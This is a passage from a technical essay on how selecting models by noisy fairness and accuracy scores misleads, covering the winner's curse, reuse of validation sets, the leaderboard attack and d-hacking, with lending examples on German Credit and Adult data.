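Suppose the search has no limit and returns the pipeline with the smallest measured gap. If ten pipelines all have a true gap of 0.10, with independent errors, the smallest measured gap will average about 0.025. Each score is an unbiased estimate on its own, but the winning score is biased downward because the search favours pipelines whose errors make their gaps look smaller. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate.

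If the differences between pipelines are large compared with the noise, the winner is usually the best pipeline, and its score is less inflated. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, quantify this for three options whose estimates have a standard error of 1. When the options are equally good, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. The excess falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard error apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart. (The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation.) On German Credit, one standard error is 0.058, so if three pipelines had true gaps 0.058 apart, the winner's gap would look about 0.03 too small. On Adult, the same three pipelines would be seven standard errors apart, and the bias would practically disappear.

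More candidates make it worse, though slowly, and shared errors make it milder. If a share λ of the error variance V is common to all N candidates and the candidates are equally good, the expected bias of the best score is

√(V(1 − λ)) · m_N

where m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the bias in this form. The value of m_N is 1.54 for ten candidates, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. For the signed difference between men's and women's rates on German Credit, ten candidates produce a bias of 0.089 with independent errors and 0.040 if λ is 0.8. (A search that minimises the absolute gap cannot go below zero, which is why the figure above was 0.075 and not 0.089.)

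The common part of the error drops out of the formula because it averages to zero over many possible validation sets, as *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) notes in a similar derivation for a freshly drawn set. But a lender has only one validation set, and if the women in it are unrepresentative, every score still contains that error.

A hard limit creates the same bias even when there is only one pipeline. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) showed that people systematically overvalue an option when they choose it because its estimate cleared a threshold. When the pipeline with a true gap of 0.10 passes the 0.05 limit on German Credit, its measured gap averages 0.027, which looks like a comfortable pass.

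FairBO-style searches combine the two effects, since they discard every pipeline over the limit and then take the most accurate of the rest. When less fair pipelines are more accurate, this favours the ones that passed by luck. Suppose ten pipelines have a true gap of 0.02 and 74 per cent accuracy, and ten others have a true gap of 0.10 and 76 per cent accuracy. Each of the fairer pipelines has a 58 per cent chance of passing, so at least one will almost certainly pass if errors are independent. But there is also an 88 per cent chance that at least one of the less fair pipelines will pass, and the search will then choose a less fair one, leaving aside the noise in accuracy. At a correlation of 0.8 among the less fair pipelines, that chance is still 42 per cent.

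Fairband's results on public datasets drop from validation to test, which fits this account. The effect also occurs with metrics other than fairness. Feurer and colleagues tried 40 random configurations of a random forest on German Credit, and the set of best trade-offs between precision and recall on the validation data did not carry over to the test data.

An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval does not solve the problem, because its guarantee applies to a pipeline chosen without looking at its score. *Uncertainty-Aware Fairness-Adaptive Classification Trees* (2024) uses the standard interval for a difference between two rates, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This interval is still worth calculating because it shows how little 300 rows can establish. Even a measured gap of zero would have an interval from about −0.11 to 0.11. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's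 Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) provides a correction for selected winners that remains valid however the candidates' errors depend on one another.

### Why an unselected model looks less fair than it is

For a single pipeline that nobody selected by its score, the measured gap tends instead to overstate the true gap. An absolute gap cannot be negative, so when two groups have equal true rates, a sampling error in favour of either group raises the measured gap. A pipeline that approves exactly 72 per cent of both men and women would show an average gap of 0.045 on the German Credit validation set, and it would fail a limit of 0.05 more than a third of the time. The bias shrinks as the true gap grows, and at a true gap of 0.10 the average measured gap is 0.102.

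Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that statistical noise inflates measures that summarise disparities across many groups. Their argument uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function, such as the absolute value, is at least as large as the function of the average. For measures they could not analyse this way, including the difference between the best- and worst-served groups, they ran simulations with 5,000 people divided equally among five to 150 groups. Every measure overstated the true disparity, and the error grew as the groups got smaller. A model could therefore appear to discriminate more by language than by age only because there are more languages than age bands.

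The measured variance between groups equals, on average, the true variance plus the average of the groups' squared standard errors, so Lum and colleagues subtract an estimate of the second term. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, adds sampling noise a second time. In simulations with 100 groups and no true disparity, the bootstrapped 95 per cent intervals never contained the true value, with or without the correction. After subtracting the noise from both sources, the intervals contained it more than 99 per cent of the time. On the Adult dataset, the uncorrected intervals suggested clear differences in true-positive rates by race and by age, while the doubly corrected ones included zero.

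The correction suits an audit of one finished model, but it would do harm if applied to the winner of a search. The search has already made the winner's measured gap too low, and the correction would lower it further. With two groups, the correction amounts to subtracting the squared standard error from the squared gap, which on the German Credit validation set would turn any measured gap below about 0.058 into zero. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that ignoring estimation error produces both false alarms and missed harms. Missed harms are the greater worry in a pipeline search, because the search discards the pipelines that raise false alarms, including some good ones, and keeps those that pass by mistake.

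### Fairness overfitting during training

Training can also make a model look fairer than it is, before any selection on a validation set. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how much smaller a neural network's fairness gap is on its training data than on new people. They did not run a search over configurations.

They define the gap of a model w on a dataset S, with n₀ people in one group and n₁ in the other, as

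ℓ(w, S) = | (1/(n₀ + 2)) Σ f(w, xᵢ) − (1/(n₁ + 2)) Σ f(w, xᵢ) |

Each sum runs over one group, and f is the model's output, between 0 and 1. The added 2 prevents division by zero when a group is empty. The *fairness generalisation error* is the model's average gap on fresh samples minus its gap on the training data, averaged over possible training sets. Because the fresh samples come from the same process and are the same size as the training data, both terms contain the upward bias that Lum and colleagues described. The difference between them therefore mostly reflects the effect of fitting the model to particular people. A generalisation error of zero does not mean that the measured gap is correct.

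Laakom and colleagues compared ordinary training with three *regularisers*, penalties that discourage unequal treatment during training. One penalises the gap in treatment between groups (DiffDP), and the other two penalise statistical dependence between group membership and the model's predictions (HSIC and Prejudice Remover). On the COMPAS data, with gender as the sensitive attribute, all four methods had larger gaps on new data than in training, especially when training data were scarce. Some regularisers slightly reduced this difference, called the generalisation error, but others increased it, in certain cases to double that of ordinary training. Each point on their graphs summarises 1,050 training runs, so the pattern is unlikely to come from a few unusual splits of the data.

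A regularised model can have twice the generalisation error of an ordinarily trained one and still be much fairer on new data. For example, a regulariser might reduce the gap on the training data from 0.15 to 0.02 and end with 0.08 on new data, while ordinary training gives 0.15 on the training data and 0.18 on new data. The doubling does mean that the training gap of 0.02 can't be trusted. In a pipeline search, the validation set catches this kind of overfitting, because the network never trained on the people in it. The validation score of a single regularised pipeline is as reliable as any other, and it becomes too favourable only when the search uses it to choose a pipeline.

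Laakom and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the generalisation error. In its simplest form, the bound for selection-rate gaps is

error ≤ √( (n/2) · E[ (1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2))² ] · I(W; V) )

I(W; V) is the mutual information between the trained model and the features and group labels of its n training examples. It measures how much the model depends on the particular people in that data. The other factor in the bound depends on the group sizes, through nearly the same 1/n₀ and 1/n₁ as in the standard error of a gap, and is smallest when the groups are equal in size. COMPAS is about 80 per cent male, and with 1,000 training examples, an 80–20 split makes the bound 56 per cent higher than an even split would, if the mutual information stays the same. For equalised odds, the bound depends on the smallest subgroup defined by both group and outcome, such as women who reoffended.

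The bound suggested filling half of every training batch from each group as a remedy. On COMPAS with 2,500 training examples, this reduced the gender gap on test data from 0.098 to 0.008 for HSIC and from 0.026 to 0.003 for DiffDP, but only from 0.136 to 0.126 for Prejudice Remover. Laakom and colleagues present the improvement as support for their theory, but the HSIC results don't fit it well. Overfitting should shrink with ten times the data, yet without balanced batches, HSIC's test gap was 0.101 with 250 training examples and 0.098 with 2,500. Balancing may have helped HSIC mainly by changing what the penalty rewards, and only secondarily by making its fairness carry over to new people.

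## What reusing one validation set does to a long search

The calculations so far assumed that someone fixed the ten pipelines before seeing any scores, but most searches use earlier scores to choose later pipelines. FairBO picks its next configuration using surrogates fitted to the earlier validation scores, and an evolutionary search recombines the pipelines that scored best. If the validation set happens to contain unusually creditworthy women, some kinds of pipeline will look fairer than they are, and the search will propose more like them.

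Statisticians call such a sequence of choices *adaptive*. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, write it as

f_t = A(f₁, R₁, …, f_{t−1}, R_{t−1})

Here f_t is the model tried in round t, R_t is its score, and A is the rule, human or software, that picks the next model. From the second round on, the model depends on the validation data through the earlier scores, even though it was never trained on that data. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) identifies this lack of independence as the reason classical confidence bounds fail. Grid search and random search largely avoid the problem because they use the scores only to choose the final model.

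### How fast the error can grow

For k models fixed in advance and n people in the validation set, a standard bound is

Pr(at least one score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

The exponential part comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average of n independent values between 0 and 1 lands far from its expectation. The factor k comes from adding up the risk over all k models. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives ε = √(ln(40k)/2n), so the error bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of k. On 300 validation rows, with 95 per cent confidence, ten accuracy scores are all within 0.10 of their true values, 500 scores are within 0.13, and 50,000 are within 0.16.

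For a fairness check, the same formula has to use the size of the smaller group. For the approval rate among 93 women, it gives a worst-case error of 0.18 with ten models and 0.23 with 500. Typical errors are smaller.

For an adaptive search, the bound has to cover every model the search might have tried. An accuracy measured on n rows can take n + 1 different values, so there are n + 1 possible second models, (n + 1)² possible third models, and so on. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) counts (n + 1)^(k−1) possibilities after k rounds. The logarithm of that number is roughly k ln n, so the bound grows like √(k/n), apart from a logarithmic factor, compared with √(log k / n) for a non-adaptive search. On 300 rows, the bound is 0.30 after ten adaptive rounds and exceeds 1 after about a hundred, at which point any accuracy satisfies it. Hardt and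 Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the adaptive guarantee as exponentially worse in k.

The true k is often larger than the number in the software's log. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, point out that people often try several ways of preparing their data by hand and neither recognise this as tuning nor report it. An analyst who runs a 500-configuration search, changes how missing incomes are filled in, and reruns the search on the same validation set has used that set 1,000 times.

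### The leaderboard attack

A bound that grows like √(k/n) might simply be pessimistic. Blum and Hardt showed that it isn't, with an attack on the public leaderboard of a machine-learning competition. The organiser knows the correct yes-or-no labels and returns a score for each list of guesses. The attacker knows nothing about the problem and does the following:

1. Write down k lists of random guesses.
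2. Submit each list and note its score.
3. Keep the lists that got at least half the labels right.
4. For each person, submit the majority guess of the lists kept.

Suppose there are 300 hidden labels and 500 random lists of guesses. A random list gets 50 per cent right, give or take 2.9 percentage points. The 250 or so lists that survive step 3 got more than half the labels right by luck, and they average 52.3 per cent. Each list therefore has a 52.3 per cent chance of being right about any one person, and because the lists are nearly independent, their majority vote is right about 77 per cent of the time. That equals the accuracy of the lender's pipeline in the opening example, but on new people the attacker's guesses would be right only half the time.

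Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The leaderboard score improved steadily with the number of submissions, but the final submission was still no better than random guessing on the other 8,000 labels.

The same method can distort a measured selection-rate gap. Suppose 500 rules approve or refuse people at random, but each always gives the same answer for the same application. In the long run, each rule approves half of the men and half of the women. On a validation set of 207 men and 93 women, about half of the rules will happen to approve a larger share of the women than of the men. By the same calculation, a majority vote of those rules would approve about 86 per cent of the women and 31 per cent of the men in the validation set, but 50 per cent of each group among new applicants. If a pipeline disadvantages women, letting such a vote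 decide borderline cases could cancel the measured gap without changing the real one.

No AutoML tool deliberately does this. But Mania and colleagues note that the attack resembles selective ensembling, in which an analyst combines the models that scored well, and some AutoML tools build their final model this way. These tools combine trained models rather than random guesses, so much less of the score comes from luck.

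Blum and Hardt's defence, called the Ladder, announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Records are rare among random submissions: in a series of 500, only about seven beat everything before them, even without a margin. The attacker then has about seven useful lists to combine in place of 250. Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts who only check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are following the same rule without knowing it, which may be why reuse often does little harm. (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed another kind of reusable holdout, which belongs with the safeguards discussed later.)

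Random search comes close to this rule because it changes its chosen pipeline only when a score beats the best so far, though it accepts improvements of any size. Bayesian optimisation doesn't, because it fits its surrogate models to every score.

Adding a second objective weakens the protection further, because a configuration can then set a record in more than one way. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards with several criteria that users can weight as they like. For any fixed number of criteria, the data needed for reliable scores still grows only as log k. Once the number of criteria is on the order of log k, the data needed grows as √k, the same rate as if the leaderboard had to report every score accurately.

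They also attacked four collections of language-model tests with five to ten criteria each. Each submission was a random rule for choosing which of two language models answers each question. One attacker saw a score only when a submission set a new overall record. The other saw the full set of scores for any submission on the Pareto front. Each attacker then combined the promising rules by majority vote. The resulting system never ranked first on held-out questions, but it ranked first on the reused questions in 49 per cent of trials with the single score and 95 per cent with the Pareto front.

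A search that trades accuracy against one fairness gap has only two criteria, and the theory is still reassuring for that number. Checking several fairness measures across age, race and sex could easily bring the total to ten criteria. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development without an attacker.

### Why reuse looked harmless in competitions

In 2019, two large studies looked for overfitting from the reuse of test data and found little. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) examined 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle scores submissions on a public part of the test data during a competition and uses a private part to decide the winner. If competitors had overfitted to the public part, their private scores should have been worse than their public scores.

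Machine learning competitors who repeatedly scored submissions on the same public test set mostly did not overfit to it. In the most popular competition scored by accuracy, which drew 35,247 submissions, accuracy on the public and private test sets was almost identical. Even among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the two differed by at most about one percentage point in the four largest accuracy competitions.

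Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had clearly larger differences. In one, the way the data was split made the public and private parts unlike each other. Another had about 4,000 test examples, but they came from only seven people. The other three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues treat all five as outliers and suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. Setting these competitions aside is sensible for judging Kaggle, but a lender with 300 validation rows is closer to the three small ones than to the typical competition.

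The other study concerned ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new set, but the models kept almost exactly the same order. Each percentage point gained on the old set corresponded to more than a point on the new one, so the more accurate models lost less. If years of reuse had led to overfitting, the newest models should have lost the most, since their designers had the most feedback to learn from. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder.

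One explanation for why reuse had done so little harm is that models tend to make the same mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were typically both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of images. Models with the same accuracies but independent mistakes would agree on 62 per cent. Because the errors overlap so much, testing another model adds little chance of getting a high score by luck. With ImageNet's 50,000 images, the ordinary bound allows about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, before the risk that any score is off by more than one percentage point exceeds 5 per cent. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold. They also found high similarity among models from a random hyperparameter search and from an architecture search, so the explanation extends to automated searches.

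ImageNet's thousand categories also helped limit overfitting. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that as long as an attacker makes relatively few submissions, reaching a given amount of overfitting with m categories takes at least about m times as many submissions as the binary bound suggests. Random guesses are rarely right when there are many categories, so each score reveals less about any one label. Their best attack on ImageNet gained about 3 percentage points from 5,000 submissions by using an existing model to narrow each image down to a few likely categories, a step that is unnecessary with only two categories.

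### What protects a loan decision

A lender lacks most of these advantages. Its pipeline has only two outcomes, approve and refuse, so it doesn't benefit from having many categories. Its validation set may be one-thirtieth the size of the Kaggle minimum, and the fairness check uses only part of it.

Similarity between pipelines still helps with fairness metrics, but less than with accuracy. Two pipelines that agree on 92 per cent of 300 applicants disagree on 24 people. If all 24 are women, that is a quarter of the women in the validation set, and the pipelines' selection-rate gaps could differ by up to 0.26. Overall agreement is therefore a poor guide to agreement within a small group, and the bounds that Mania and colleagues derive would need the agreement rate within each group.

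The lender has one advantage over a leaderboard because its optimiser isn't designed to exploit the validation set. It proposes ordinary learning algorithms with ordinary settings, and most of the difference between good and bad scores is real. The √(k/n) rate describes how much a search could overfit in the worst case, so experiments are needed to show how much searches usually overfit.

### How often a search ends up worse

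Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured this on a large scale. They distinguish two quantities. *Meta-overfitting* is the difference between an incumbent's test error and its validation error. *Overtuning* is how much worse the current incumbent is on test data than the best incumbent the search has had so far:

overtuning at time t = test(λ*_t) − min over t′ ≤ t of test(λ*_{t′})

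Here λ*_t is the incumbent after t configurations. The first two rows below come from an example in the paper, and the third adds another incumbent.

| Incumbent | Validation error | Test error | Meta-overfitting | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Third | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

The second incumbent's validation error is far too optimistic, but replacing the first incumbent with it was still right. The third looks better on validation but is worse on new data, so stopping the search earlier would have given a better result. To compare different tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the largest improvement in test error that any incumbent achieved over the first. In the table this is 0.02/0.05, so the search lost 40 per cent of its gain. They call overtuning severe when this value is above 1, which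 means that the final configuration is worse than the first one tried.

They regard meta-overfitting as the lesser concern, because a search uses validation scores mainly to rank configurations, and a ranking can be right even when every score is too optimistic. But meeting a fixed fairness limit depends on the size of the gap, not just on the ranking. So for a search with such a limit, meta-overfitting of the gap matters most, and it can occur even with zero overtuning.

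Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs that recorded both validation and test scores. They found no overtuning in about 60 per cent of runs, and in 70 per cent the loss was less than a tenth of the possible gain. Overtuning was severe in about 10 per cent.

These percentages leave out the roughly 38.5 per cent of runs in which no incumbent improved on the first configuration's test score by at least 0.001, because dividing by such a small improvement would give meaningless values. But some of those runs may have started with a good configuration and abandoned it for a worse one. The true share of searches that end up worse than they began could therefore be higher or lower than 10 per cent.

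One collection showed almost no overtuning, while in two others it occurred in more than half of the runs and was severe in more than 15 per cent. One of those two is closest to the lender's situation, with ten yes-or-no prediction tasks and only 500 to 5,000 rows for training and validation. Schneider and colleagues used its 14,400 random-search runs, of 500 configurations each, to study what makes overtuning more likely.

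- **Budget.** Longer searches overtuned more often, but with diminishing effect. In the fitted model, the odds of overtuning more than double over the first 380 or so configurations and then level off.
- **Dataset size.** With 5,000 rows, the odds were about half of what they were with 500. When overtuning did occur, it was about a third smaller relative to the possible gain.
- **Learning algorithm.** CatBoost, which builds many decision trees in sequence, had five times the odds of a simple linear model. More flexible algorithms give the search more ways to fit the validation set by luck.

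Cross-validation also reduced overtuning, as the later section on safeguards discusses.

Schneider and colleagues' most direct test of adaptivity compared random search with two Bayesian optimisers, HEBO and SMAC3, on the same tasks over 250 configurations. The score was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The odds of overtuning were 9 per cent higher for HEBO and 21 per cent higher for SMAC3 than for random search. But when the Bayesian optimisers did overtune, they lost about a quarter less of the possible gain than random search did. HEBO also finished slightly closer to the best configuration it had tried than random search did.

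The Bayesian optimisers did not fall far behind random search, which they should have done if adaptive reuse were causing anything close to worst-case damage. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the surrogate may help by smoothing over noise in individual scores. A surrogate-guided search therefore seems to carry about the same risk as a random search of the same length, at least at a few hundred configurations and for accuracy-like scores.

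Their results also give some support to the theory about categories. In two of the collections, yes-or-no tasks were more prone to overtuning than tasks with several categories. But the two kinds of task used different scores, and the type of score also affects overtuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of categories.

### Do longer searches overfit more?

Two earlier studies, both summarised by Schneider and colleagues, disagree on whether trying more configurations increases overfitting. Fabris and Freitas ran the AutoML system Auto-sklearn on 17 datasets in 2019. They often found worse scores on test data than on validation data, especially with 1,000 rows or fewer, but the size of the drop did not correlate significantly with the number of configurations tried. Schröder and colleagues (2025) compared random search with SMAC3 on 64 datasets. They split the drop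 into two parts, one caused by picking the best score at the end and the other by the optimiser adapting to the validation data. The second part grew with the number of configurations.

The later study is probably right, and the earlier one was probably too small to detect the effect. Even the bias that comes from picking a winner grows slowly. By the formula for the winner's curse, going from 100 to 1,000 equally good candidates increases it by only 29 per cent, which is easy to miss among 17 datasets that differ in size and difficulty. Fabris and Freitas also looked at the total drop, in which a small adaptive part could go unnoticed. Schneider and colleagues found a budget effect that rises and then levels off, which agrees with Schröder's result and would also be hard to detect among searches that were all long.

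Schröder and colleagues found that larger validation sets reduced the part of the drop that comes from selection, but the adaptive part could persist. SMAC3 also overfitted more than random search, though it did slightly better on test data. It is still the better choice for a user who only wants the most accurate model, but perhaps not for one who must stay under a fairness limit. The limit applies to the pipeline's actual gap, and the gap measured on validation data may be further from it when the optimiser adapts more.

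### Trade-off curves that do not carry over

Someone who chooses from a Pareto front relies on each configuration's position on the curve, and Feurer and colleagues describe two ways that position can be wrong on test data. The configurations may change places without any of them dominating another, so that someone who picks the one that looked fairest gets one that is less fair than its neighbour. Or some configurations may dominate others on the same curve.

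Feurer and colleagues used precision and recall in their experiment, not fairness. For a model that flags bad credit risks, precision is the share of flagged people who are bad risks, and recall is the share of bad risks that it flags. They used random search to tune a random forest and a linear model on German Credit, with 600 rows for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. They measured the quality of a front by its hypervolume, which is the area it covers on the precision–recall plot, so larger is better.

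Once some configurations on the front are dominated on test data, there is no single right way to compute this area, so Feurer and colleagues compute it twice. The optimistic version uses the configurations that remain best on test data, as if the user had chosen luckily, and the pessimistic version uses the worst ones on the same front.

| Configurations tried | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
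| Random forest, validation | 0.566 | 0.636 | 0.643 | 0.656 |
| Random forest, test, optimistic | 0.583 | 0.613 | 0.627 | 0.638 |
| Random forest, test, pessimistic | 0.565 | 0.597 | 0.606 | 0.572 |
| Linear model, validation | 0.580 | 0.594 | 0.633 | 0.634 |
| Linear model, test, optimistic | 0.599 | 0.580 | 0.599 | 0.592 |
| Linear model, test, pessimistic | 0.597 | 0.563 | 0.586 | 0.564 |

The validation figures cannot fall as the search continues, because adding configurations never makes a front worse. For the random forest, increasing the search from 200 to 500 configurations improved the optimistic test result and hurt the pessimistic one, so the longer search found better models but also added worse ones to the front. For the linear model, tuning ten times as long increased the validation area by 9 per cent, while both test figures fell slightly.

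These numbers come from a single split with 200 test rows, so the small differences may be noise. The optimistic figures also depend on discarding the dominated configurations, which a real user couldn't do without looking at the test data. The experiment still shows that a steadily improving validation front is not evidence that the models on it are improving.

### The missing measurements of fairness

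None of these reuse studies used a fairness metric. The Kaggle competitions used accuracy and similar measures, the ImageNet studies used accuracy, and Schneider and colleagues reanalysed ordinary performance scores. Feurer and colleagues list the trade-off between fairness and predictive performance as future work. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a survey of how each stage of building a model affects fairness, found no paper that measured how testing and validation choices affect fairness later on.

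*SPARC* (2024), which introduces a method for training fairer models, offers a small check on whether fairness scores from the validation set hold up on test data. The researchers split three medical datasets into 80 per cent for training, 10 for validation and 10 for testing. They chose hyperparameters using only the validation part, then reported accuracy and a measure of equalised odds on both held-out parts. On a lung-cancer dataset, the unfairness measure rose from 0.00148 on validation to 0.00166 on test for their method, and fell from 0.00728 to 0.00721 for an ordinary model. This is what one would expect if selection had favoured lucky fairness scores, but differences this small could easily be chance. The check compares one chosen setting per method and doesn't vary the length of the search.

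The drop was steeper in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), where a fairness penalty made face-recognition models fairer on their training data but not significantly fairer on validation or test data. This overfitting happened during training, so the result doesn't show what happens once a search has used the validation set hundreds of times.

The closest evidence is still the drop in fairness from validation to test in the Fairband experiments. Those results cover only finished searches, so they can't show whether the drop grew during the search. Researchers could find out with little more than existing software by running a fairness-aware search, recording every incumbent's selection-rate gap on both the validation set and a large set of people the search never uses, and comparing the two gaps after 10, 100 and 1,000 configurations.

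## Searches for less discriminatory models, tested on new data

Several research teams have run simpler versions of this test on tabular data. They train many similar models, choose the one with the smallest gap between groups, and measure its gap again on data from other people. The chosen model is still fairer than average on some datasets but not on others.

### Many models with the same accuracy

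These searches rely on *model multiplicity*, the fact that many equally accurate models can treat individuals or groups differently. Two credit models may both be right 77 per cent of the time but make mistakes on different people, so that one approves far more women than the other. A lender could choose the model with the smaller gap in approval rates between men and women without losing accuracy. US discrimination law calls such a model a less discriminatory alternative, and *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that multiplicity makes one available in nearly all cases where an algorithm has a disparate impact. Lenders already look for these alternatives, but Black, Bogen and colleagues found that firms differ widely in how they search when they interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in US lending for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026).

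In principle there is a lot of room for improvement. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, measure a model's usefulness to a firm as its true-positive rate minus w times its false-positive rate, where w is the relative cost of a false positive. They prove that an equally useful model with no selection-rate gap exists whenever the current model's utility is at most

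U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, w·n₂/n₋) · (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would and would not repay, and b₁ and b₂ are the shares of each group who would repay, where group 1 has the higher share. For the 200 applicants in the opening example, with w set to 1, the threshold is 1 − 1 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.80. The lender's pipeline approved 78 of the 100 people who would repay and 24 of the 100 who would default, so its utility was only 0.54. Approving 40 creditworthy people from each group would close the gap and give a utility of 0.80.

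That rule requires knowing in advance who will repay, and Laufer and colleagues warn that a model can exist in theory without being available or easy to find. They also show that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, although a program with full information about the population can approximate it efficiently.

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, studied the *Rashomon set*, all the models within some error tolerance of the best possible one. Searching the set for the fairest model gave a much smaller fairness gap than picking a model at random, a result that *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites as a reason to search. Dai and colleagues advise firms to set the tolerance at the largest loss of accuracy the business can accept, because the set grows very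 quickly as the tolerance increases. Firms should then expect to lose that much accuracy, since on large datasets the average model in the set falls short of the best one by the full tolerance.

But Dai and colleagues count every way of assigning yes or no to a fixed list of people as a separate model. For 300 applicants there are 2³⁰⁰ such models, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and ordinary training could never produce many of them. Some are just memorised answers, like the winning entry in the leaderboard attack, and can't be used to decide on a 301st applicant. The result therefore shows how small a gap a search could reach on the people it already has, not how small the gap will be on new people.

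### The fairest model changes with the split

In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) coined the term "d-hacking" for choosing, deliberately or not, a model whose good fairness score is due to chance in the sample. The term comes from p-hacking, in which researchers vary an analysis until the result becomes statistically significant.

To demonstrate the risk, they trained four types of model to reduce the selection-rate gap between women and men. They used German Credit and a set of 2,754 mortgage records from Boston, known as HMDA after the law that requires lenders to report such data. They randomly split each dataset ten times, with 80 per cent of the rows for training and 20 per cent for testing. The table gives the average gap on the test data, and the gap on the split where logistic regression, the worst type on average, had its best result.

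| Selection-rate gap, per cent | HMDA, average | HMDA, chosen split | German Credit, average | German Credit, chosen split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.61 | 12.79 | 8.92 | 6.27 |
| Logistic regression | 20.08 | 6.74 | 9.22 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 9.47 | 10.92 | 8.59 | 3.59 |
| Support vector machine | 9.01 | 8.40 | 8.13 | 5.01 |

On the mortgage data, logistic regression had about twice the average gap of the other model types, yet it looked like the fairest on the chosen split. A lender who ran only that split and picked the type that looked fairest would have chosen the one with the largest average gap.

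On German Credit, noise in the test set could explain most of the pattern. The test set is a fifth of the data, or 200 people, and about 62 of them are women if the faulty gender codes are accepted as they stand. With approval rates like those assumed earlier, the standard error of the gap is about seven percentage points, and a model with no true gap would show a gap of five or six points on average. The four averages are too close together to show which type is worst. Even a model with a true gap of seven points would have about a 40 per cent chance of showing a gap of 0.8 points or less on at least one of ten independent splits.

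The change on the mortgage data, from 20.08 to 6.74, is harder to attribute to the test set alone. Each new split changed the training data as well as the test data, so the experiment can't show whether the model itself was fairer that time or the test sample happened to make it look fairer.

The experiment also differs from a pipeline search, because Black and colleagues varied the splits and did not run an optimiser over configurations. The only search was Fairlearn's grid of ten candidates inside each training run. They picked the split in the table afterwards, because logistic regression did best on it. The table therefore shows that misleading splits exist, but not how often a lender would get one. A smaller experiment in their appendix is more worrying on this point. They made five splits of German Credit and used a training method designed to protect subgroups defined by several attributes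 at once. On the first split, logistic regression had the smallest gap of the four model types, 0.85 per cent, but its average gap over all five splits was the largest, 9.85 per cent.

Friedler and colleagues had already reported this instability in 2019. They compared methods for fair prediction on many random splits and found the results sensitive to the split.

### Ten thousand retrained models

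Laufer and colleagues ran an experiment much closer to a real search, because they chose a model on one set of people and tested it on another. They split the Adult and German Credit datasets into training, evaluation and test data. They then trained 10,000 versions of each type of model, usually by drawing a new random sample of the training rows, with replacement, for each one. For random forests, they also tried changing only the random seed, the number that determines the algorithm's random choices.

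They then simulated a firm's search by drawing up to 100 of these models, choosing the one with the smallest gap between women and men on the evaluation data, and measuring it on the test data. They repeated each simulated search 2,000 times. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the models drawn, which is what a firm could expect if it trained only one model. The last column shows how often the chosen model also had the smallest gap on the test data.

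| Dataset and model | What varied | Change in gap | Change in utility | Also fairest on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | training rows | −0.0453* | −0.0110 | 73.1% |
| Adult, logistic regression | training rows | −0.0170* | −0.0189* | 63.9% |
| Adult, random forest | random seed | −0.0058* | +0.0130* | 29.8% |
| Adult, random forest | training rows | −0.0096* | +0.0119* | 37.4% |
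| German Credit, decision tree | training rows | −0.0019 | −0.0008 | 1.1% |
| German Credit, logistic regression | training rows | −0.0136 | −0.0061 | 1.8% |
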